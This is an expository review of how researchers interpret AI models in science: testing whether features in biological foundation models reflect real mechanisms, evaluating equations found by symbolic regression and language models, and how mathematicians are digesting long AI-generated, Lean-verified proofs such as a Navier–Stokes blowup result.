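Finally, researchers alter a feature and watch the output. Kendiukhov set 50 labelled features in Geneformer to zero, one at a time. For the median feature, the effect on genes covered by its label was 2.36 times the effect on other genes, so the labels were roughly right about what the features did. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which means the features had no specific effect. However, the scGPT test may be flawed, because Kendiukhov had not kept the real gene-activity values and gave every gene the same value.

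### The network and the cell

Switching off a feature tests whether an account describes the network, but not whether the same mechanism exists in the cell, because the output that changes is only a prediction about cells. To test that, researchers have to intervene on real cells, for example by reducing the activity of one gene and measuring which others respond.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) object in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability research interprets "the model, not the world". Their clearest example comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the planets' paths accurately but had not learned Newtonian mechanics, so even a perfect account of how the networks work would not explain why distant planets take longer to orbit.

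An account can also be true of the cell without describing the network. This is easy to miss because the labels come from databases of known biology. If a feature is labelled "cell division", the label names a real process whether or not the network uses the feature that way.

### Successes with protein models

Protein models have given the best results so far. Researchers using a sparse autoencoder called InterPLM found thousands of features in the protein model ESM-2 that correspond to binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. Others have studied attention, the part of a network that controls how much each position in the input draws on every other position. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63 per cent of strong attention links join amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 per cent by chance. This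 is probably because amino acids that touch tend to mutate together during evolution, so each helps predict the other.

These accounts are fairly easy to check against real proteins, because the Protein Data Bank contains more than 250,000 known structures. It is harder to show that the network relies on the patterns, and the review cautions that a correlation between attention and structure is not enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) found that features closely correlated with a concept did not always control what the models generated. But some interventions have worked. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers changed features in a protein model and so influenced the structure that a second model, ESMFold, predicted.

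The accounts can also suggest new hypotheses. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined features associated with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features matched known stabilisers, such as disulfide bonds, and others pointed to amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising. These are how-possibly explanations until a laboratory tests them. Cai and colleagues point out that a model that predicts which amino acids touch does not represent the forces that fold the protein.

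### Genes that vary together

Single-cell models have been less successful. Biologists want to use them to learn which genes regulate which others. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If gene A regulates gene B, their activity will often rise and fall together, but the same is true if a third gene regulates both. The correlation also doesn't show whether A regulates B or B regulates A.

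The scGPT and Geneformer papers presented attention as a way to infer which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this in 37 analyses and concluded that attention mostly reflects genes that vary together. The most informative tests compared Geneformer with an experiment in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time and recorded which others changed. The score is the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Attention scored 0.704 and an ordinary correlation between the genes scored 0.703.

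A much simpler measure, how much each gene's activity varies from cell to cell, scored 0.881. A gene's variance is the same whichever other gene the biologists suppress, so it contains no information about what regulates that gene, only about how easily its activity changes. In retinal cells, attention (0.747) beat correlation (0.658), but variance again beat both (0.866).

Kendiukhov also removed attention heads, the units that compute attention. Removing the 50 heads whose links best matched known regulation made no significant difference to the score, while removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly, to 0.697. The heads that looked like regulatory circuits evidently did not function as such, and an account based on them would fail both checks.

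The sparse autoencoders led to a similar conclusion. Suppressing a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of 100 cases, but the changes matched a transcription factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors. Training the autoencoder on a wider range of tissues raised this to 5. The list of known targets is incomplete, so the true figure could be higher. Kendiukhov ran the suppression and head-removal tests only on Geneformer, so the case against scGPT is weaker.

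### An algorithm for blood-cell development

A model that doesn't capture causal regulation can still contain other useful biology. Kendiukhov's *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (March 2026) reported extracting a reusable algorithm for how blood cells develop from stem cells into branches such as red cells and lymphocytes. Two AI agents, one running analyses and the other trying to reject them, first searched dozens of candidate patterns in scGPT. Kendiukhov then turned the one pattern that survived into a three-stage algorithm.

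The first stage copies weights from scGPT's attention heads without changing them. If *x* is a list of 1,200 gene-activity values, and *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the average weights in the early, middle and late layers, it computes

*f*(*x*) = [*xA*₁ − *xA*₂ ; *xA*₂ − *xA*₃]

These 2,400 numbers represent how the network's processing of a cell changes from one part to the next. In the second stage, a small adaptor compresses them into 10 numbers. It learns to place cells so that the distances between them match the number of developmental steps between their types on biologists' chart of blood cells. In the third stage, a small readout learns a particular task, such as telling two kinds of T cell apart.

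Kendiukhov tested the algorithm on 564,253 cells not used to build it, and trained and tested the readouts on different donors. The table compares the algorithm with two established methods and with unprocessed gene activity. The first column is a rank correlation with the known order of development, the next two are the probability of ranking a pair of cells correctly, and the last is accuracy averaged over the stages.

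| Method | Order of development | CD4 or CD8 T cell | Monocyte or macrophage | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted algorithm | 0.439 | 0.867 | 0.951 | 0.552 |
| Palantir | 0.331 | 0.750 | 0.946 | 0.423 |
| scVI | 0.274 | 0.849 | 0.916 | 0.512 |
| Unprocessed gene activity | 0.266 | 0.805 | 0.833 | 0.567 |

The algorithm ordered cells best, although these correlations ignore whether the order runs forwards or backwards. With direction included, its correlation fell to 0.249, still the highest. Unprocessed gene activity was better than the algorithm at identifying stages. The approach also failed on a small set of lung data, where the correlation for branches left out of training was 0.058.

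One of scGPT's 96 attention heads could do the classification tasks about as well on its own. Kendiukhov broke its weights down into 64 factors and removed them one at a time. Four factors accounted for 66.2 per cent of the total loss of accuracy, and their genes matched known programmes of development. One separated B cells from T cells and natural killer cells. These four factors are the part a biologist could read as a mechanism, but keeping only those four reduced accuracy at identifying a cell's branch from 0.820 to 0.572.

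It is uncertain whether this account describes scGPT. The extracted algorithm uses scGPT's weights, but Kendiukhov removed the factors from that algorithm and not from scGPT, so the experiment does not show that scGPT relies on them.

It also does not show that the factors are mechanisms in the cell. The adaptor learned from a chart of known development, and the same chart supplied the correct order for the test. This is partly a case of what Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out". But scGPT's weights also contributed something, because a network trained directly on gene activity was worse at telling the T cells apart (0.828 against 0.856). The work included no experiments on cells, and all three of these studies of single-cell models have the same sole author. Independent replication would make the findings much more secure.

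### The Mechanistic Invariance Test

DNA models also contain recognisable biology. For example, Evo 2 has features that correlate with the short sequences where transcription factors bind. In *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (April 2026), Cheng and Zhang asked whether such models follow a rule about where these sequences must be.

In the bacterium *E. coli*, an enzyme starts copying a gene at a stretch of DNA called a promoter. Many promoters contain two short sequences, the −35 box and the −10 box, about 17 letters apart. A mutation in the −10 box weakens the promoter, but other sequences can compensate. One of these, the UP element, consists mostly of the letters A and T and works only upstream of the −35 box.

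Cheng and Zhang assembled 650 sequences of 100 letters each, in eight classes. These included broken promoters, broken promoters with compensation, and scrambled controls, which had the same letters as the compensated promoters but had the UP element in the wrong place. Each model gave every sequence a likelihood, a measure of how natural it looks. The table gives the proportion of comparisons in which the compensated promoter scored higher. A model that followed the rule would score near 1 in both columns, and a model that guessed at random would score about 0.5.

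| Model | Compared with broken promoter | Compared with scrambled control |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Evo 2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| GROVER | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Caduceus | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Simple model with positions (about 100 parameters) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| The same model without positions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Only HyenaDNA's score of 0.63 was reliably above chance, probably because the UP element adds A and T. When Cheng and Zhang raised the proportion of these letters from 30 to 80 per cent and kept the boxes unchanged, the likelihoods rose in all three models tested, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Evo 2 and Caduceus gave slightly higher scores when the UP element was in the wrong place.

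This test limits what anyone could find inside the networks, even though it does not examine their internals. If a model's scores do not depend on the position of the UP element, a faithful account of those scores cannot include a rule about that position. A researcher who reported such a rule would probably be drawing on textbook knowledge rather than on the model.

Cheng and Zhang built the biological rules into the simple model, so its success shows that the test can be solved but doesn't show that a network could learn the rules from data. They tested only a small version of Evo 2, and HyenaDNA's training data, the human genome, contains no bacterial promoters. Likelihood is an imperfect measure of a promoter's strength, because weak promoters also occur in nature.

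### Beyond successful examples

A few good examples are weak evidence for an account of a network, because even a poor method will sometimes produce them. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 papers on interpreting machine learning in genomics. Of these, 86 per cent used only one method, and nearly half judged the results by eye. Most reported between one and three successes, usually without reporting whether other cases had failed. Only 2.81 per cent tested an interpretation in a laboratory.

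Zhou and colleagues then audited five methods that score how much each part of a DNA sequence contributes to a prediction. They applied the methods to three networks that predicted whether each of five transcription factors would bind to a sequence, and took the real binding sites from a database of experiments. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. For CTCF, a factor with a long, distinctive binding site, the methods typically covered more than half of the site. For SP1 and TBP, they nearly always missed it. Hiding the highest-scoring positions also had little effect on the predictions for SP1 and TBP, so the explanations failed to identify what the networks relied on as well as where the factors bind.

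An author could make any of these methods look reliable by publishing three CTCF examples. Zhou and colleagues therefore want researchers to report failures, as clinical trial investigators must report adverse events. They also want researchers to measure consistency, faithfulness and biological validity across many cases.

### What biologists have gained

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) came closest to a test on people in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*. They asked an immunologist to interpret 20 sparse-autoencoder features and 20 individual neurons from each of two models, scGPT and scVI, without revealing which were which. The immunologist could interpret more of the features than the neurons, and gave the features labels such as "cytotoxic lymphocyte". For nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor an automatic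 comparison with known pathways found an interpretation.

This is useful evidence that the features are easier to interpret than neurons, although it comes from one person. It does not show that the immunologist learned anything, because recognising a group of genes as typical of a cytotoxic lymphocyte relies on knowledge they already had.

Laboratory confirmation is rare. Cai and colleagues describe a case in which researchers simulated deleting genes in Geneformer to find possible treatment targets for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and later experiments supported those targets. Biologists gained promising targets without having to understand how Geneformer selected them, and the experiments confirmed only its predictions, not an account of how it works.

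None of these studies measured biologists' understanding before and after they read a mechanistic account, and there may be no such study yet. It could use what-if questions in pairs, one about the network and one about the cell:

| Change | Question about the network | Question about the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Move the UP element downstream of the −35 box | Will Evo 2's score rise or fall? | Will the promoter still benefit from it? |
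| Suppress gene B, which gene A regulates | Which features in Geneformer will change? | Will the activity of gene A change? |
| Remove a factor from the blood-cell algorithm, or suppress its main genes in stem cells | Which cell types will the algorithm confuse? | Which kinds of blood cell will become scarce? |

In the first pair, Evo 2's score rises slightly, but the promoter loses the benefit. A biologist who says both will fall understands promoters but not the model. In the second pair, someone who knows only that A and B vary together might expect A to change, but someone who knows which one regulates the other would not, unless B also affects A.

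The third pair needs more care, because experts may remember the answer. One of the four factors gives a large weight to the gene CSF3R and has a label that mentions monocytes and macrophages. A reader might infer that losing the gene would mainly reduce those cells, but haematologists already know that patients with damaging mutations in CSF3R are short of neutrophils. A haematologist's correct answer would therefore be weak evidence of whether the account helped. A fairer test would use genes for which nobody has yet published the effects of suppression, and a laboratory would do the experiments to find the answers.

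## Equations found by AI and whether people can use them

Equations are easier to use than the features inside a cell model, which biologists have to label before they can interpret them, because scientists can substitute numbers into an equation and compare it with existing theory. Symbolic regression is the main automatic method for finding equations.

### How symbolic regression works

One of the first systems was BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the 1970s. As King explains, it searched measured quantities for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant. For the planets, *T*²/*a*³ is such a ratio.

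Vinuesa and colleagues describe two modern approaches to finding equations. Genetic programming builds formulas by combining simple operations, and PySR is a widely used example. Sparse regression starts with a list of candidate terms and looks for the fewest that describe the data. Its best-known version is SINDy.

Suppose somebody drops a ball in a vacuum and measures how far it has fallen after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. The measurements are 5.0, 19.3, 44.5 and 78.2 metres, and they contain small errors. A search might return three formulas for the distance *d* after *t* seconds:

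| Formula | Length in symbols | Average error on the measurements | Prediction for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 16.3*t* | 3 | 10.5 m | 163 m |
| *d* = 4.9*t*² | 5 | 0.25 m | 490 m |
| *d* = −0.4*t*³ + 7.85*t*² − 6.45*t* + 4 | 17 | 0 | 324.5 m |

The ball actually falls 490 metres in 10 seconds. The longest formula has four adjustable numbers and there are only four measurements, so it fits them exactly, including their errors. It also implies that the ball has already fallen 4 metres when it is released and is above its starting point after 20 seconds.

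PySR scores each formula by how much it reduces the error per added symbol. The second formula reduces the first's error by about 5 metres per added symbol, while the third reduces the second's by only 0.02 metres. PySR would therefore select *d* = 4.9*t*², but it also reports the other formulas so that a scientist can choose.

This choice is based on parsimony. Vinuesa and colleagues call a model parsimonious if it is only as complex as the data require, and they argue that such models are less likely to fit noise. On their account, Galileo's constant gravity predicted the paths of real falling objects less accurately than Aristotle's theory, which used density, but Galileo had captured a basic principle to which later physicists could add air resistance.

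### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the observed movements of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Beisbart's objection to this result is about how much physics the researchers supplied.

They used NASA's records of 31 bodies at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, and kept the last three years for testing. First they trained a graph network, a neural network that represents objects as points and their interactions as links. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the network computed an interaction from the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each. The program added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by the body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusted the network and the numbers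 until the accelerations matched the observed ones.

They then used PySR to find a formula for the interaction the network had learned. Searching for a formula directly in the orbital data would have taken far longer, partly because the masses were unknown. PySR tested over 100 million formulas, built only from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The one with the highest score was

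**F** = −*GM*₁*M*₂**r**/*r*³

Here **r** is the displacement between two bodies and *r* is its length, so the force weakens with the square of the distance.

Lemos and colleagues had supplied much of the physics. Their model divided the total interaction on each body by that body's number, which is Newton's second law and makes the number a mass and the interaction a force. They also made the interactions within each pair equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. They gave the network only relative positions and rotated the data at random during training, which encouraged it to learn a force that does not depend on direction in space. They also used logarithms of distance and gave PySR the distance as an extra input.

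The rest came from the data: the inverse square, the product of the masses, the gravitational constant and the masses themselves. The first estimates of the masses were wrong by 9.1 per cent on average, but the error fell to 1.6 per cent when Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's interaction with the formula and estimated the masses again. The estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

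The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network had, so it did not reproduce the network exactly. Physicists could tell that it was closer to the truth because they already had Newton's law to compare it with.

### Equations without a known answer

The same approach has produced new formulas. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes one that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. Vinuesa and colleagues list new equations for turbulent fluids, plasmas and geophysical flows, found by sparse regression.

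In nuclear physics, *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) presents formulas for how protons stream out of collisions between heavy nuclei. The researchers ran PySR 25 times because the search is partly random. They considered only formulas for which no alternative was both shorter and more accurate, and rejected any that became infinite within the range of the data. If two were about equally accurate, they chose the simpler one. These criteria are sensible, but none concerns what the terms mean physically, and different criteria might have selected different formulas.

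### Equations proposed by language models

Language models can use their knowledge of a field to propose formulas, but they may remember the answer instead of discovering it. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) tried to prevent this with 239 problems based on known equations, either rewritten in unfamiliar forms or with invented terms added. On textbook equations, the models' errors dropped suddenly, which suggested that they were remembering the equations rather than working them out gradually.

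Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested fourteen models on 118 problems from current research. In one setting, the models tried to improve on published formulas for real data. A fit score of 50 means a formula did as well as the best published one, and 100 means perfect prediction. The validity score is the percentage of scientific requirements from the source papers that the formula met. In the other setting, the models ran simulated experiments to discover an altered version of a published formula. Recovering only the published part scored 50, and the whole altered formula scored 100.

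| Model | Fit to real data | Scientific validity | Recovery of altered formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51 | 83 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 81 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | 47 | 79 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 56 | 33 |

On average, GPT-6 roughly matched the best published formulas. But fit was a poor guide to validity. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid in only 53.6 per cent of comparisons (counting ties in validity as half), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that does not exist. The weaker models proposed formulas as good as the leading models' but submitted worse ones, so part of their difficulty was choosing which formula to submit.

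*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models for an explanation as well as a law. Eleven models investigated 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as hidden particles or forces that changed over time. Each model chose its own experiments, then submitted a short account of the physics and a program that predicted movements. The best models passed about half of the worlds. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

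Discovery is harder still when a model has to find out for itself that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), a discovery counted only if the model stated the altered law correctly and had sufficient evidence for it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7 per cent of cases, and ten other models never did. Claude Opus 5 also stated the correct law in 16.7 per cent of cases, but never with sufficient evidence.

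All three studies used language models as judges. Huang and colleagues compared their judge with five experts and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports the scores, but the scores measure what the models wrote, not whether it helped a reader.

### Why an accurate formula may not explain

Several formulas can fit the same data almost equally well. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports a method whose squared error on biology problems was less than a ten-millionth of the variation in the data, yet the method recovered the true formula only about 17 per cent of the time. A comparison method had an error of about 0.001 on familiar conditions and 163 on unfamiliar ones. Researchers therefore often test formulas outside the range of the training data, as *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) does. Such a test would reveal the flaw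 in the longest formula for the falling ball, but it cannot distinguish between two formulas that differ only under conditions nobody has tried.

A formula can also be correct without anyone knowing what its terms mean. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, examined 16 papers on finding equations. All of them treated a compact formula as interpretable, and only two also considered its physical mechanism. Rowan and Doostan reply with an invented equation for the concentration *c* of a substance in a moving fluid:

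∂*c*/∂*t* + *λ*₁ ∂*c*/∂*x* − *λ*₂ ∂²*c*/∂*x*² − *λ*₃*c* + *λ*₄|∂*c*/∂*x*|*c* = 0

The first term is the change over time. A scientist would recognise the next three as the flow carrying the substance along, diffusion, and a chemical reaction. The last term is just as short, but it matches no known process. A scientist could calculate with it but could not say whether heating the fluid would raise or lower *λ*₄.

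Their second example shows how much depends on the reader. Suppose a force *F* pushes on the end of a beam and moves it by

*u* = *λ*₁*F* − *λ*₂*F*²

An engineer will read the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam becoming stiffer as it bends. The formula also predicts that, beyond *F* = *λ*₁/(2*λ*₂), pushing harder moves the beam less, which the engineer will dismiss as an error. If *F* is instead the hours a student spends studying and *u* is their exam result, the formula is the same, but it is no longer clear what the terms represent or whether the downturn is real. The engineer could interpret the formula only because they already knew how beams bend.

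Rowan and Doostan conclude that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic principles, or if it fills a known gap in a theory derived this way. By this definition, a new basic law is not interpretable when someone first finds it. Rowan and Doostan still see a use for compact formulas, because someone may later derive them, as Newton derived Kepler's laws. Their definition seems too strict as an account of explanation in general. On Woodward's view, a formula that correctly predicts the effects of interventions explains something even if nobody can derive it.

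Papers on symbolic regression usually measure readability by counting symbols. *GENSR* (2026), for example, describes formulas with fewer symbols as more human-readable. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) points out that *f*(*g*(*h*(*x*))) has half as many symbols as *f*(*x*) + *h*(*x*)*g*(*x*) but can be harder to reason about.

### Tests on people

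The largest experiments are older than most of these systems and did not involve science. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four preregistered experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 members of the public. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions from a linear formula. The formula used either two of the facts or all eight, and only some participants were shown it. The two-fact formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom.

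In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the short formula guessed its predictions best, while those who saw the long one guessed worse than people who saw no formula. When estimating prices, people who saw the short formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the long formula's predictions. Nearly everyone would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the predictions.

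The formula made a large error on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula, whether short or long, corrected this error less than those who could not. The third experiment did not find this difference. Its participants estimated every price before they saw the formula, which may have made them notice the odd apartment. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, but it essentially disappeared when a message warned participants about the unusual combination of rooms. These results roughly support the usual summary, that people better predict the output of a short visible formula but miss its large errors, though seeing the long formula also made people more likely to miss them.

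In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the formula's prediction. Those who had seen the short formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they remembered its numbers. Remembering them would help in forward simulation but could mislead people on a what-if question, such as how much a third bathroom would really add to the price of a one-bedroom apartment.

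Studies with scientists have mostly collected ratings. In a 2022 competition that de Franca and colleagues organised, programs produced formulas to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York state. One infectious-disease expert, who was also an author of the study, rated each formula from 1 to 5 for the statement "I trust this model". A program called uDSR got the highest overall score, which combined trust, accuracy and simplicity. Its formula for deaths was fairly simple, with one interaction between variables. The expert could see each formula's accuracy and simplicity scores while rating it, so the rating was not an independent judgement of whether the formula made sense. *ERBench* (2026) notes that a later publication, SRBench++ (2024), also had experts rate interpretability.

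These ratings measure trust or perceived understanding. No published study appears to have given scientists a newly discovered equation and tested whether they could answer new questions about the phenomenon.

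## Mathematical proofs written by AI and how readers come to understand them

A proof is easier to check than an equation fitted to data, because a computer can check every step. AI systems now write proofs that pass this check, but some are so long and dense that mathematicians accept the result without knowing why it holds. However, the code that the computer checks can also help people understand the argument when the proof is short.

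### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. The user writes the theorem as a formal statement, then gives a series of commands that reduce it to simpler statements until nothing remains to prove. A small program called the kernel accepts the finished proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from definitions and theorems that Lean has already accepted. A language model can therefore attempt a proof thousands of times without anyone having to read the failed attempts.

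Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, describe the limits of this guarantee. The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from particular axioms and definitions, but not that the statement means what its author intended, or that the result is new or important. Suppose someone wants to prove that *x*² − 1 is never prime when *x* is an integer greater than 2, but accidentally gives Lean two assumptions, *x* > 2 and *x* < 2. Lean will accept a proof, because no number satisfies both assumptions and anything follows from a contradiction. Only a person who reads the statement will notice that the theorem applies to no numbers. In research mathematics, a statement can rest on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in one of them is much harder to see.

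Lean can also accept a proof when the prose argument it was meant to formalise is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a wrong proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The theorem was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in which neither factor can be negative. GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation in its Lean proof, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the Lean code had passed could easily have concluded that the original argument was right.

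Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. If they are right, no automatic method can guarantee that the Lean version of a proof matches the written one, although people can still compare the two in particular cases.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point at which a quantity such as speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blowup, and OpenAI's answer was that it can happen.

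According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It constructs a flow that blows up under a smooth outside force. This answers one version of the prize problem, but most people who mention "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean a version without a force, which remains open. Readers can use Lean to check a proof of either version, but not to decide which version matters more.

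OpenAI published a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. Soon afterwards, Gamburd noted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the full paper. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct. But James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans".

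Computer checking does not by itself make a proof obscure. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted proofs of blowup for two related systems of fluid equations. They had also used AI and verified their work in Lean. According to Gamburd, Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. OpenAI's proof had no human author who could explain it in this way.

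### What its first readers did

Some mathematicians began to rewrite the proof. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, present what they call a "readable and accessible version" of one part of it, and claim no original contribution. Their starting point is the pair of equations

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* = Δ*u* + *f*

∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure and *f* is the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

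Anyone can write down a flow that satisfies the second equation and blows up, then use the first equation to calculate the force that would produce it. But the force will normally blow up too. The achievement is to find a flow that becomes singular while *f* stays smooth.

The construction starts with a vortex that spins around an axis and shrinks towards a single point. Near the middle of the vortex, its width is proportional to the square root of the time remaining before blowup. Whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the vortex therefore becomes ten times narrower, and its speed rises slightly more than tenfold. Its length shrinks a little more slowly than its width, so the vortex becomes longer relative to its width.

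This vortex does not quite solve the equations with a smooth force. Substituting it into the equations leaves two terms. One vanishes faster than any power of the remaining time, so it can become part of *f*. The other comes from a stress in a shell around the axis and is too large to include in *f*. The second half of the proof removes this term by adding rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), which covers the pulses, followed in November.

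Lei and Ren's first part alone is more than 175 pages, longer than OpenAI's entire paper. They kept the explicit calculations, explained how the pieces of the construction determine one another, and wrote out in full the argument for the innermost part of the vortex. They also introduced a simpler, linear model of that part to show why OpenAI's choices there work. So the original was hard to read mainly because it lacked the explanations that connect one calculation to the next, rather than because of its length.

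In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol identified the main structural features of the flow in OpenAI's proof and asked what would happen if the force were analytic instead of merely smooth. Analytic functions are much more rigid than smooth ones, because their values in one small region determine their values everywhere else. The paper proves that an analytic force rules out the singularity for a class of flows with a similar structure. Answering this what-if question is better evidence that the three mathematicians understood the proof than a faithful summary of its 166 pages would be.

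Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5. Both bounds come from summing terms over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The terms shrink with the third power of the frequency in the paper and with the fourth power in the Lean code. Both sums are finite, so the paper's lemma may well be right, but Lean has not checked it. The difference is bigger for a bound involving the fluid's pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

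Despite these differences, Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. But the Lean code does not establish that the paper's individual lemmas, which are what mathematicians would reuse, are correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

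As of early November 2026, mathematicians mostly believed the theorem but were still trying to follow the written proof. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said it was reflecting on the news that the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute does not seem to have ruled since, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

### Whether understanding will follow

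Three weeks before the announcement, Tao (2026) anticipated this situation in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warning that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, communicating it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the field's standard theory, often with a better proof than the first. AI has greatly accelerated the first two, so proofs may pile up unread before they reach the other three.

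Tao finds the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI systems close to flawless, but says they often dwell on trivialities and hurry past or even obscure the most interesting steps. They also often fail to explain how a result relates to earlier work. They can do better, at least on shorter problems. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, expert referees judged both correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four AI systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

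Tao expects AI exposition to improve, but he warns that it could become too polished. When a human author has struggled with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Tao gives the example of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered with frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later sought them out.

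This is one exceptional reader's experience, and Tao doesn't cite an experiment. An experiment could give two groups the same proof, one in an evenly polished version and the other in a version that marks the difficult steps, and then give both groups the same test. If Tao is right, the first group might find the proof easier but do worse on the test.

The more optimistic view is that a proof's initial obscurity doesn't matter much, because understanding will follow. OpenAI seems to have relied on this view in its recent releases. On 26 October, it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast certain algorithms can be. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI released both results so that experts could start working out what they meant.

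This view has some merit. Mathematicians have often replaced a difficult first proof with a better one, as Tao assumes in his last stage. Formal verification also gives readers a reason to persevere, because they know they won't discover partway through that the theorem is false. Mathematicians were rewriting and extending the Navier–Stokes proof within a month of its appearance.

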